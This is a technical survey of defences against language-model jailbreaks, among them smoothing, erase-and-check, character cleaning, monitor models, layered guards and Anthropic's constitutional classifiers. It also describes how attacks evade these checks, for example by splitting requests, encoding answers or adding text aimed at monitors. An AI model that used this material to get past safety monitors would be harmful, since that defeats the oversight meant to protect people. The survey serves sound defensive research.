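Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that randomly changing 10% of the characters in a suffix found by automated search could reduce the attack success rate to below 1%. Because a defender does not know whether a prompt contains such a suffix, or where, SmoothLLM makes random changes throughout several copies of the prompt. It runs the model on each copy and checks whether each answer is harmful. The user receives an answer from whichever group is larger, harmful or harmless.

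Let *α* be the chance that one altered copy produces a safe answer. With an even number of copies *N*, where a tie counts as safe, the chance of a safe result is:

*Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 to t = N*

Here *C(N, t)* is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*. If *α* is 80%, a vote among ten copies gives a safe result 99.4% of the time. If *α* is 20%, it does so 3.3% of the time, which is much worse than using a single altered copy. Voting makes the more common outcome even more likely, so it helps against a suffix that breaks easily but can make a jailbreak that survives typos more reliable.

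Robey and colleagues derived a guarantee by assuming that a jailbreak fails exactly when at least *k* characters of its suffix have changed. This let them calculate *α*, and from it the chance that the defence works. They called the assumption a simplification, though it roughly matched what they saw with gibberish suffixes. The assumption does not fit role-play prompts, which have no separate suffix and mean the same thing with a few letters wrong, so the guarantee does not cover them.

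With ten copies, the main model has to run ten times for every request, and random typos make its answers worse. Robey and colleagues described this loss as modest but not negligible. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) found the trade-off unfavourable and reported that random character changes gave only moderate protection against fluent attacks written by another AI model.

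That paper proposed a variant called semantic smoothing, which uses rewrites such as paraphrases and summaries instead of typos. The rewrites preserve the meaning of an innocent question better than typos do, but they also preserve the meaning of a harmful one, so the method has the same weakness as ordinary paraphrasing.

### Erase-and-check and its certificate

Kumar and colleagues developed erase-and-check, a defence with a firmer guarantee. It uses a safety filter, a model that labels text as harmful or safe. The procedure checks the whole prompt, then deletes tokens one at a time from the end, checking again after each deletion, until it has deleted *d* tokens. If the filter flags any version, the procedure labels the original prompt as harmful.

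Suppose an attacker adds a 20-token suffix to a harmful request *P*. After 20 deletions, exactly *P* remains. If the filter recognises *P* as harmful on its own, erase-and-check must flag the attacked prompt too, whatever the suffix contains. For every suffix *s* of at most *d* tokens:

*detection rate of erase-and-check on P + s ≥ detection rate of the filter on P*

Because of this, Kumar and colleagues could calculate a guaranteed detection rate by testing the filter only on plain harmful requests, without running any attacks. Meta's Llama 2, used as the filter, recognised 92% of 520 such requests. A much smaller classifier they trained for the task recognised all 120 in its test set. With suffix deletion, Llama 2 let through about 97% of harmless prompts and the small classifier 98%.

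The certificate is correct, but it holds only if the filter already recognises the original request and the attacker leaves that request intact, adding no more than *d* tokens. If the attacker rewrites the request as a story, deleting tokens will not recover the original wording. The 100% figure may also be too high for real use, because the test requests came from the same collection as the classifier's training examples.

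#### The cost of checking every version

Erase-and-check requires much more computation when the added tokens could be anywhere in the prompt. For a 100-token prompt and a limit of 20 added tokens, a suffix requires at most 21 checks. A single block anywhere in the prompt requires about 2,000, and scattered tokens would require more than 10²⁰. The small classifier took about 0.3 seconds per prompt for blocks of up to 30 tokens, but 28 seconds for just six scattered tokens.

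More checks also mean more chances of a false positive. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless fragments and its errors were independent, 21 checks would flag about 2% of harmless prompts, and 2,000 checks would flag 86%. Real errors are correlated because versions of the same prompt resemble one another, so the increase would be smaller. Kumar and colleagues found that Llama 2 made more mistakes on harmless prompts when it had to check more versions.

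They also tested faster versions that give up the guarantee. Checking a random 30% of the shortened prompts caught more than 90% of suffix attacks, in less than 0.03 seconds per prompt. For this test, the researchers had searched for suffixes that would fool the small classifier itself, and without the deletions it missed every attack with a 20-token suffix. A trained filter can therefore be as vulnerable to gibberish as the model it protects.

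### Cleaning up characters

Some jailbreaks disguise text at the level of individual characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes characters that are invisible on screen and many that look alike. Developers can convert a prompt to plainer text before the model or any other filter processes it, which takes almost no computation.

One cleaning step deletes invisible characters. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such characters can carry an adversarial suffix, and suggests that perplexity filters or checks on the model's answer could catch it. Deletion is more direct, but some invisible characters hold certain emoji together or affect how letters join in Persian, so a filter that removes all of them will damage some harmless text.

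Unicode normalisation converts different forms of a character into a standard one. For example, it can turn the extra-wide Latin letters used in East Asian typesetting into ordinary letters, so that a filter recognises the words they spell. The broadest form also turns "x²" into "x2", which changes the mathematical meaning. Normalisation does not convert Cyrillic letters into identical-looking Latin ones, so developers need a separate list of lookalikes to catch those substitutions.

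A third precaution is for the software to treat anything a user types as ordinary text, even if it looks exactly like a reserved control token. Chat systems use these tokens to mark where the developer's instructions end and the user's message begins. If a user could type them, the model might process part of the message as instructions from the developer. This precaution prevents exact forgeries with almost no inconvenience to users, but a user can still write that a message comes from the developer, and the model may treat it as if it did.

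Cleaning can undo only changes to the characters themselves. Xu and colleagues describe attacks that make small surface edits to a prompt, such as adding spaces and separators or reordering the tokens. A program can easily remove extra spaces, but restoring the original order requires some understanding of the text's meaning.

### Results on recent models

Most of the figures for paraphrasing, SmoothLLM and erase-and-check come from 2023 tests against gibberish attacks. In 2026, Pratap and colleagues tested these kinds of defence against their 100 fluent jailbreaks. They also tested self-denoised smoothing, which hides 30% of a prompt's tokens, asks the model to fill the gaps and takes a vote over several such copies.

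Four of the six models refused all 100 jailbreaks without any added defence. The table gives the average attack success rate, as well as the rates for the two weaker models and for DeepSeek-r1, one of those four.

| Defence | Average of six models | Granite 4.1 | Phi-4 | DeepSeek-r1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 56% | 24% | 0% |
| Perplexity filter | 11.5% | 52% | 11% | 1.2% |
| SmoothLLM | 15.2% | 49% | 38% | 4% |
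| Erase-and-check | 13.2% | 43% | 20% | 11% |
| Semantic smoothing | 16.0% | 62.5% | 32% | 1.5% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 10.7% | 28% | 36% | 0% |

No defence lowered the average by more than 2.7 percentage points. Erase-and-check gave the same result whether it could delete a tenth of the prompt or half of it, as one would expect if the harmful intent is spread through the whole text.

Pratap and colleagues also conclude that defences sometimes make a model less safe, but their evidence is weak. Their main example is SmoothLLM on Phi-4, where the attack success rate rose from 24% to 38%. They suggest that random typos disrupt the surface features that trigger a refusal, which is plausible given what retokenisation did to Vicuna. However, they also measured an attack success rate on DeepSeek-r1 of 11% with erase-and-check and 0% without it. Erase-and-check is designed only to block prompts,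 so it should never make a model answer one it would otherwise refuse. Differences of around ten points may therefore come from chance or from how the researchers ran the test.

The finding that none of these defences protects consistently is more reliable, because it does not depend on any single cell of the table. The choice of model made a much larger difference than the defences did. Someone running an open-weight model on their own computer would have been safer against these jailbreaks with one of the four stronger models and no filter than with Granite 4.1 and any of the five defences. However, the jailbreaks in this comparison were all single messages, and some of the stronger models did much worse when the attack was spread over several turns.

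### Their place in deployed systems

Perplexity filters take little computation and can still be useful as one check among several. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a filter Google tested on Gemini worked extremely well against an attack made of unreadable tokens but poorly against readable attacks. Google expected false positives on code, web addresses and mathematics. But the filter might need no extra computation, because a model already calculates the necessary probabilities when it processes text.

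With false positives this common, it makes more sense to examine high-scoring prompts further than to block them. Jain and colleagues proposed, for example, that a system paraphrase only the prompts that a perplexity filter has flagged. Most users would then get answers to their original wording, and those whose prompts were wrongly flagged would get a somewhat worse answer instead of none.

Methods that need many model runs are harder to justify. Xu and colleagues note that such defences can multiply the cost of each request and slow the answer. Xu and colleagues also report that developers usually build input filters from classifiers or hand-written rules. The safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic have described for their 2026 models likewise rely mainly on classifiers that judge the meaning of text.

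A perplexity filter could help protect those classifiers, since Kumar and colleagues showed that a gibberish suffix can also make a classifier miss a harmful prompt. But attackers now have less reason to use gibberish. According to Xu and colleagues, most current jailbreaks change the prompt as a whole, which takes less computation than searching for individual tokens.

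## Why a second model can catch what the first lets through

A filter that measures how unusual a prompt looks cannot recognise a harmful request in ordinary language. A language model often can, because it processes what the text means. Many developers therefore have a second model check the exchange, although it is the same kind of system as the one the jailbreak has fooled. There are four reasons to expect this to work:

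- The monitor only has to judge whether text is harmful, and has no duty to help the user.
- It can read the main model's answer as well as the request.
- The attacker usually can't see its verdict in detail.
- A prompt that breaks the main model must also get past the monitor.

Ryan Greenblatt made an early and detailed version of this argument in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* (January 2024), written with contributions from Buck Shlegeris. He argued that a company could prevent catastrophic misuse even if each of its models stayed as easy to jailbreak as GPT-4. Whether it can do so depends mainly on how often the model and its monitors fail on the same prompts.

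### A model with only one task

Wei and colleagues attributed many jailbreaks to a conflict between helpfulness and safety. A monitor that only returns a verdict should largely avoid this conflict.

In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) tested the simplest version of the idea. They got GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to write harmful answers, then showed each answer to another copy of one of these models and asked it whether the answer was harmful. The monitor had no extra training and did not see the original prompt.

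The researchers used 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each model. GPT-3.5 flagged 98% of its own harmful answers and all of Llama 2's, with no false positives. Llama 2 caught as many harmful answers but also flagged 9% of its own harmless answers and 38% of GPT-3.5's. When the question came before the text instead of after it, those false positive rates rose to 42% and 80%. The harmless answers Llama 2 flagged included instructions for opening a spreadsheet.

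A model can therefore recognise harm in text that it would write when jailbroken, so giving it a different task helps. But the test was easy, because the researchers hand-picked explicitly harmful answers from Llama 2 and nobody tried to fool the monitor. The researchers also failed to reproduce the gibberish-suffix attack.

A monitor can also revert to following instructions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guard models, which are trained to classify text as safe or harmful. Some prompts made two of them write harmful content instead of judging it. Developers can prevent this by restricting the monitor's output to "yes" or "no", as Phute and colleagues suggested, but the verdict can still be wrong.

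### Reading the answer

A jailbreak can disguise the request, but the answer still has to be useful to the attacker. For example, a prompt may look like the opening of a novel, while the answer contains recognisable instructions for making a weapon.

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested ten attack methods against systems that filter both the request and the answer. Without a filter, one method, an automated search for fluent prompts, succeeded on 98% of harmful requests to Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, flagged 67% of these prompts and 81% of the answers. Only 13% of the exchanges passed both checks, whereas 33% would have passed if Llama Guard had read only the prompts. OpenAI's moderation filter let through 37% of the exchanges.

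Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every technique they tested can be detected by at least one filter, but a developer who installs only one may not have the filter that detects a given attack. Also, most of the attacks were designed to beat the main model, not the filters.

An attacker can also try to disguise the answer, for instance by asking for it in code. For a service limited to biology, Redwood Research suggests rejecting any request that the monitors do not identify as a biology question, so that exchanges they cannot interpret are blocked by default. This rule would be much harder to apply to a general chatbot, whose users have good reasons to ask for translations, computer code and unusual formats.

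Reading the answer helps less against splitting, since the answer to each part can look as harmless as the request.

### What an attacker learns from a block

Developers can hide a monitor's scores, one of the signals that Xu and colleagues say make automated attacks efficient. The attacker then sees only whether the request went through, but can still use that to learn which wordings to abandon.

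Redwood Research proposes limiting the number of attempts by also monitoring for jailbreaking and banning users who try it. The company running the model might send the most suspicious 0.2% of queries to human reviewers, and refuse the most suspicious 2% or pass them to a weaker model. Refusing more queries prevents more harm immediately, but it gives attackers more feedback. Attackers can also build a copy of the defence from open-weight models and look for attacks that transfer to the real one.

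The monitor is also a model, so it can be jailbroken too. But the attacker needs one prompt that works on both models, and fooling one can make it harder to fool the other. Xin and colleagues found that some advanced attacks evaded the filters but became less effective overall.

A good attacker may still need only a few attempts. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, protected Vicuna-7B, a small and weakly trained open-weight model, with a guard model similar to Llama Guard. They let the attacker check prompts against the guard, so its verdicts were not secret. They ran two kinds of attack on 100 harmful requests, three times each:

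| Attack | Typical prompts tried per request | Success without a guard | Success with the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search that recombines stock sentences | 720 | 74% | 3% |
| AI model that rewrites the request | 24 | 22% | 19% |

The guard recognised nearly all of the prompts built from stock sentences as jailbreaks and stopped them. It made little difference against the second attack, in which an AI model rewrote the request until it read as harmless. Testing only the first attack would have suggested that the guard stops nearly all jailbreaks.

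### The arithmetic of two layers

Engineers call the use of several protections, so that the system stays safe when some of them fail, defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that AI needs this approach because no single safety technique is reliable enough. How much an extra layer helps depends on what it catches among the cases that the other layers miss:

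*chance that both miss = chance that layer A misses × chance that layer B misses when A has missed*

Suppose two layers, A and B, each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, B misses 10% of the attacks that get past A, so only 1% of all attacks get past both. If B instead misses 60% of the attacks that get past A, 6% of all attacks get past both. B still stops 40% of what A lets through, but six times as many attacks succeed as would if the failures were independent.

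Alotaibi and Ahmed write the same relationship using the correlation *ρ* between the two layers' failures, where *p* and *q* are their separate miss rates:

*chance that both miss = pq + ρ √(p(1 − p) q(1 − q))*

When both miss rates are 10%, this becomes 1% + 9% × *ρ*. The result is 1% if the failures are unrelated and 10% if the layers always fail together. The 6% in the example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56.

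Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this for monitors that check what an AI agent is about to do, such as deleting a database. The test set contained 560 actions that a monitor should block. Yang compared AI judges with a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text:

| Pair | Separate miss rates | Expected joint misses if independent | Measured joint misses |
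|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Each AI judge missed about half of the actions that the other had missed. Both were Claude models, but pairing models from different companies helped little. Yang calculated how many fully independent layers would give the same protection as each combination. Pairs of AI judges, including pairs from different companies, equaled about 1.2 to 1.4 layers, while the rules and one judge together equaled about 1.9 to 2.1.

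These figures are for agent actions rather than jailbreaks, and no attacker was adapting to the monitors. Someone who knew the 174 rules could write a harmful action that matched none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 53% of the harmful actions in a set of cases they weren't written for. The rules complemented the AI judges well only for threats that the rules covered.

### Why models miss the same attacks

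Some harmful requests are harder to recognise than others, or easier to get a model to answer, so safeguards tend to fail on the same requests even when they work differently.

Alotaibi and Ahmed checked how much of the correlation came from the requests themselves. They ran the same attack several times on Vicuna without safeguards and compared which requests succeeded in each run. The correlation between runs was 0.62. They then attacked seven safeguards separately, including the guard model, and no pair had a clearly higher correlation than that. Among the pairs that didn't include the guard model, accounting for how easily Vicuna answered each request removed 71% of the correlation.

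In Yang's data, difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on how Yang measured it. The rest could come from similarities between the models, but neither study could establish that.

More direct evidence of shared weaknesses comes from programming. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which twelve AI models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict. A majority vote among five programs gave less than half the improvement it would have given if their errors had been independent. The paper also cites research that found that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that AI judges favour models similar to themselves.

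A monitor built from the same base model as the system it protects could have many of the same blind spots. Training both on the same jailbreak examples could have a similar effect, since a technique missing from those examples would be new to both.

An attacker can also deliberately make both models fail together by including text meant to influence the monitor as well as the main model. A monitor that reads only the main model's answer is less exposed, but a jailbroken model might repeat such text in its answer. *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024) found that Llama Guard failed when researchers added adversarial suffixes to the text it was classifying.

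### Making the failures less similar

Redwood Research proposed using several monitors with different base models and training data. One might be as capable as the main model and another less capable. Some would read only the request and others only the answer. The system could also randomly remove or paraphrase parts of the text, much as SmoothLLM and the paraphrasing defences do. But removing information makes it harder for a monitor to recognise ordinary harmful requests.

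Yang's results suggest that adding a different kind of check helps more than adding another model of the same kind. For each possible group of three AI judges, Yang added either a fourth judge or the fixed rules. Across all the groups, the rules caught 86 actions that the three judges had missed, and the fourth judge caught 22. The gap narrowed to 31 for the rules and 21 for the fourth judge when Yang also counted actions passed to a human reviewer as caught.

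Making one layer more accurate doesn't necessarily make the whole system safer. After Yang added rules about cloud computing, the rule layer missed 20% fewer harmful actions. But every group of three judges had already caught the actions that the new rules caught, so the combined system caught nothing extra.

Developers should therefore test attacks on the complete system instead of estimating its miss rate by multiplying those of its parts. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined the six safeguards other than the guard model. They expected attacks to succeed on 47% of requests, based on the separate tests, but 57% succeeded. The best of the six let through 65% on its own, so the other five helped, though less than expected. Adding the guard model cut the success rate to 2%, hardly different from the guard's 3% alone. The full combination also refused 83% of harmless requests in one test set.

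### How guard models have performed

Meta introduced Llama Guard in 2023 as a general-purpose monitor that other developers could install. It is a Llama model further trained to sort requests and answers into categories of harm. A monitor can be much smaller than the model it protects. A smaller monitor takes less computing power to run but, as Wei and colleagues warned, is more likely to miss disguised requests. A mathematical proof shows that, for some models, no input filter much weaker than the model can catch every harmful prompt.

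*Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* found in 2024 that asking a general-purpose model whether text was harmful worked better under attack than Llama Guard. The researchers could still attack this defence, but less successfully. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that every general-purpose model tested as a monitor was better than Llama Guard at recognising plainly worded harmful requests.

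Two other specialised systems, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, caught none of these plain requests in some of the most dangerous categories, such as hacking. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Prompt Guard, because Meta trained it to detect jailbreaks and prompt injections rather than harmful subjects. It flagged nearly all the jailbreak prompts in Xin and colleagues' tests. Such a monitor can still be useful if the main model reliably refuses plain requests, because the monitor can then catch jailbreaks that get past the model.

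More recent guard models also struggle with unfamiliar attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* tested guard models from six organisations on 1,445 prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate overall, at 85.3%, but it scored 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks and only 33.8% on new ones, perhaps because its training data included the public prompts. IBM's Granite Guardian had the smallest gap between the two, about 6.5 percentage points, but it was also one of the two guard models that could be made to write harmful content.

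These results are for guard models that anyone can download. The leading companies now train private classifiers, such as Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, for their own models, so the results are only weak evidence of how well those classifiers work.

### Catching one query in a hundred

A monitor can miss most harmful queries and still be useful if the attacker needs many of them. Redwood Research considered a small group without top expertise that wants to build a biological weapon and needs at least 100 answers. Human reviewers can check only the most suspicious 0.1% of all queries. If each of the group's queries has an independent 5% chance of reaching a reviewer, the chance of catching at least one is:

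*1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%*

The company could then ban the user and contact the police before the group has all the answers it needs.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If ten very good answers are enough, the chance of catching the group falls to about 40%. Redwood Research considers this possibility but thinks a few answers probably wouldn't help much. If 200 separate groups tried, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one escaped detection. Redwood Research would respond by closing the service or strengthening the monitoring once more than three investigations were open.

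The calculation also assumes that the monitors have an independent chance of catching the attacker on each query. An attacker with a universal jailbreak that also reliably gets past the monitors could send 100 queries with little more risk of detection than sending one. If one group in five had such a technique, the overall detection rate could not be much above 80%, however many queries each group needed. Varied monitors are meant to make such a technique harder to find.

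Redwood Research proposed testing the whole defence by hiring red teams of biologists and AI experts who know its general design but not its secret details. The defence would pass if the teams were almost certain to be caught by the time they had made about 50 varied harmful queries.

For cybercrime, Redwood Research thought less reliable monitoring might be enough. It assumed that AI would mainly make hacking cheaper, so serious damage would take perhaps 100,000 queries rather than hundreds. A company could run cheap monitors on every query and expensive ones on suspicious queries and a random sample. That assumption is weaker now that models such as Claude Mythos 5 have expert hacking skills of their own. An attacker could do serious damage in a single long session with such a model, which leaves the monitors fewer chances to catch the attacker in time.

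## How trained classifiers and activation probes work

Anthropic has published two generations of its constitutional classifiers, which target a few dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons. The January 2025 version used two language models, one to check users' messages to Claude and one to check Claude's answers. The January 2026 version adds a probe that reads Claude's internal state, and it takes far less computation to run. Both versions stopped nearly all the attacks in Anthropic's tests, but testers found universal jailbreaks for the 2025 version and for two intermediate designs that led to the 2026 version.

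### From written rules to training examples

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of content to block and content to allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed ones include school chemistry and the properties of household products. The list of allowed content keeps the classifiers from blocking every question that mentions chemistry.

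A language model without refusal training then writes requests for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals.

Software then translates these examples, paraphrases them or rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several changes. A harmful request keeps its label when its wording changes, so the classifier learns to recognise the same content in many forms. This addresses mismatched generalisation, which Wei and colleagues described as the gap between what a model can read and what it has learned to refuse. Another model uses descriptions of known jailbreaks to generate new ones, including attacks that run over several turns.

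Sharma and colleagues also added harmless requests and answers from contractors, to reduce false positives. They found that the classifiers generally caught more jailbreaks with a larger model, more training data or more ways of rewriting that data.

Because a model writes the training examples, Anthropic can respond to a new threat by editing the constitution and generating new examples. But the classifiers cover only the subjects in the constitution.

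The researchers made the input classifier by fine-tuning a Claude model to label requests. They also trained it to block requests that set up a code for the answer to be written in, because the output classifier reads only the answer and might not be able to decode it.

### Stopping an answer partway

The output classifier estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Chatbots show an answer while they are still writing it, so if the classifier checked only the finished text, the user would already have read it. Holding the answer back until the check was done would delay every reply.

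In training, the classifier sees complete answers that already have a label, harmful or harmless. It has to predict that label from the first token, the first two tokens and so on up to the full length *T*:

*loss = λ × (error in predicting the next token) + Σ (error in predicting the label after t tokens), summed from t = 1 to t = T*

Training minimises this loss. The first term is the ordinary language-model error, which stabilises training, and the constant *λ* sets the weight of this term.

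The system can't take back a decision to stop. If the estimate passes the threshold at token 50, the user never sees token 60, even if the estimate would have fallen again by then. The highest estimate so far therefore matters more in use than the current one. But training on the highest estimate alone can be unstable, because each answer then corrects the classifier at only one token. Sharma and colleagues combined the two:

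*estimate = (1 − ω) × current estimate + ω × highest estimate so far*

The weight *ω* starts at 0 and reaches 1 three quarters of the way through training.

### Tests of the 2025 version

Anthropic first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It invited 405 people to attack the system and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months.

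Participants submitted 113 reports, and none succeeded on all ten questions. When the researchers required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, the best report succeeded on five questions. The best participant succeeded on six across all of their reports.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic could not have sold it in that form, and a filter that strict should be hard to get past. Many of the most successful reports exploited the grading rather than the classifiers, for example with very long answers that happened to include enough of the expected details. One apparent universal jailbreak was caused by a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged an answer.

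On a random tenth of the participants' prompts, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time when Claude had only its refusal training. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. Even a model with no refusal training gave a harmful answer only about 16% of the time, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the classifiers.

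The researchers then built a version that used less computing power, covered only chemical weapons and refused far fewer harmless requests. Anthropic's announcement of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 86% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The researchers had kept only prompts that worked on a model without refusal training, so the 86% does not describe jailbreaks in general. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They also required 23.7% more computing power.

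#### The public demonstration

In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 chats.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did so in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had found a borderline one. The successful methods included encodings, role-play and harmless substitutes for harmful words. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

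The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal service, it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and updated the classifiers in response. Even with these advantages, a large group of people took several days to find a universal jailbreak.

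### What the 2025 version missed

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses found in further testing. Attackers could split a harmful request across parts of the input that looked harmless separately, and have the model put them together. They could also get the model to disguise its answer, sometimes in a way that could be understood only with the request, which the output classifier was not given.

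Two attacks that combined scattered requests with disguised answers made Claude Opus 4 less capable. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. By forcing attackers to use clumsier methods, the classifiers can therefore restore some of the "jailbreak tax", the loss of ability that a jailbreak causes. But the gap between the two scores worried Cunningham and colleagues, because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's ability even less.

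### Reading the request and the answer together

The researchers replaced the two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the request first and then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it. It always reads the answer alongside the request, including any instruction to use an innocent word for a dangerous chemical. Scattered pieces of a request also tend to become recognisable once the model starts to reassemble them.

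In tests of this design, testers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Testers found 13 such attacks in 695,000 attempts against a system with separate input and output classifiers, and two in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier, which is about half the rate per attempt.

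Four of the 13 attacks worked on all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

These counts are small. At the older system's rate, 226,000 attempts would produce about four high-risk attacks on average, and would produce two or fewer by chance about one time in five. A better reason to expect an improvement is that the exchange classifier can interpret text that the older output classifier could not.

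The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the older pair, because a larger model now had to read every answer.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues arranged two exchange classifiers in a cascade. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes those it flags to a larger, more accurate classifier, which determines whether to block them. If the small classifier flags a harmless question, the user usually notices nothing, because the larger one can clear it. The developers can therefore make the small classifier very sensitive.

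The small classifier costs about a third as much to run as the large one, and it passes on about 10% of traffic. Compared with running the large classifier on everything, the cost is:

*1/3 + 10% × 1 ≈ 0.43*

The small classifier accounts for about 77% of that, since it reads everything. With newer models and other engineering improvements, the cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier.

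If the small classifier in a cascade misses an attack, the large one never runs on it. The researchers therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their own collection of attacks. In the new tests, testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier alone.

No participant in this bounty programme found a universal jailbreak, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found some through substantial effort and with the help of automated tools.

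### How a linear probe works

Even a small classifier has to process the whole conversation again. An activation probe avoids most of this work by using numbers that the main model has already calculated.

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. These represent what the model has computed about the text so far. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

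*zₜ = w · aₜ + b*

Here *aₜ* is the list of activations at token *t*, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. Training sets *w* and *b*, while the main model stays unchanged. A function called the sigmoid then turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

*σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)*

A sum of 0 gives 50%, and a sum of 4 gives about 98%.

A single odd token can produce a very high sum in a harmless text. In training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the sums over the latest 16 tokens before they applied the sigmoid:

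*pₜ = σ((zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16)*

Suppose 15 tokens each score −4 and one scores 6. On its own, the token scoring 6 would give a 99.8% probability of harm. The average of all 16 is about −3.4, which gives 3%. If all 16 tokens score 2, the probability is 88%, so consistent moderate scores raise the probability more than a single high score does. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

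#### Training on conversations that turn harmful

The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to give a score at every token. If two conversations start with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to something dangerous, ordinary training would push the score for that paragraph towards 50%, because it appears once with each label.

The researchers solved this by giving each token's error a weight that depends on how harmful the probe already rates the text at that point:

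*weight of token t = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄)*

Here *z̄ₜ* is the averaged sum at token *t*, and the denominator sums the same quantity over all the tokens. Tokens that the probe rates as harmless get almost no weight, so the probe is barely penalized for giving a low score to the opening paragraph of a conversation that later turns harmful. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation gets a large weight and a heavy penalty. This weighting suits a system in which one high score is enough to interrupt an answer.

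#### What the probe adds

Cunningham and colleagues compared the computation needed for a probe and for a separate classifier, using two sizes of Google's open-weight Gemma 3 model. A probe on every layer of the larger model would need about 377,000 operations per token, while running the smaller one as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

They then tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from human red teaming. The probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks when it read all the layers, and more when it read fewer. It did better than the small classifier from the cascade and almost as well as the large one, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

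Together, the probe and the large text classifier let through fewer attacks than either did alone, and they did better than the two text classifiers combined. The probe's scores correlated less with the large classifier's scores than the small classifier's did, even though all three were trained on the same kind of data. Reading activations instead of text therefore seems to make the probe's mistakes less like the large classifier's.

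### The 2026 system and its results

In the final system, a probe checks every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It sends about 5.5% of them to a text classifier, and the system then combines the two scores:

*final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × text classifier score*

Anthropic ran this system on real traffic in December 2025. The table compares it with the earlier designs, with the cost of the older pair of classifiers set to 100.

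| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 28 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The announcement also reports that refusals of harmless requests fell 87% from the January 2025 figure of 0.38%, but the drop is about a third when compared with the older pair of classifiers in the table.

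Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak.

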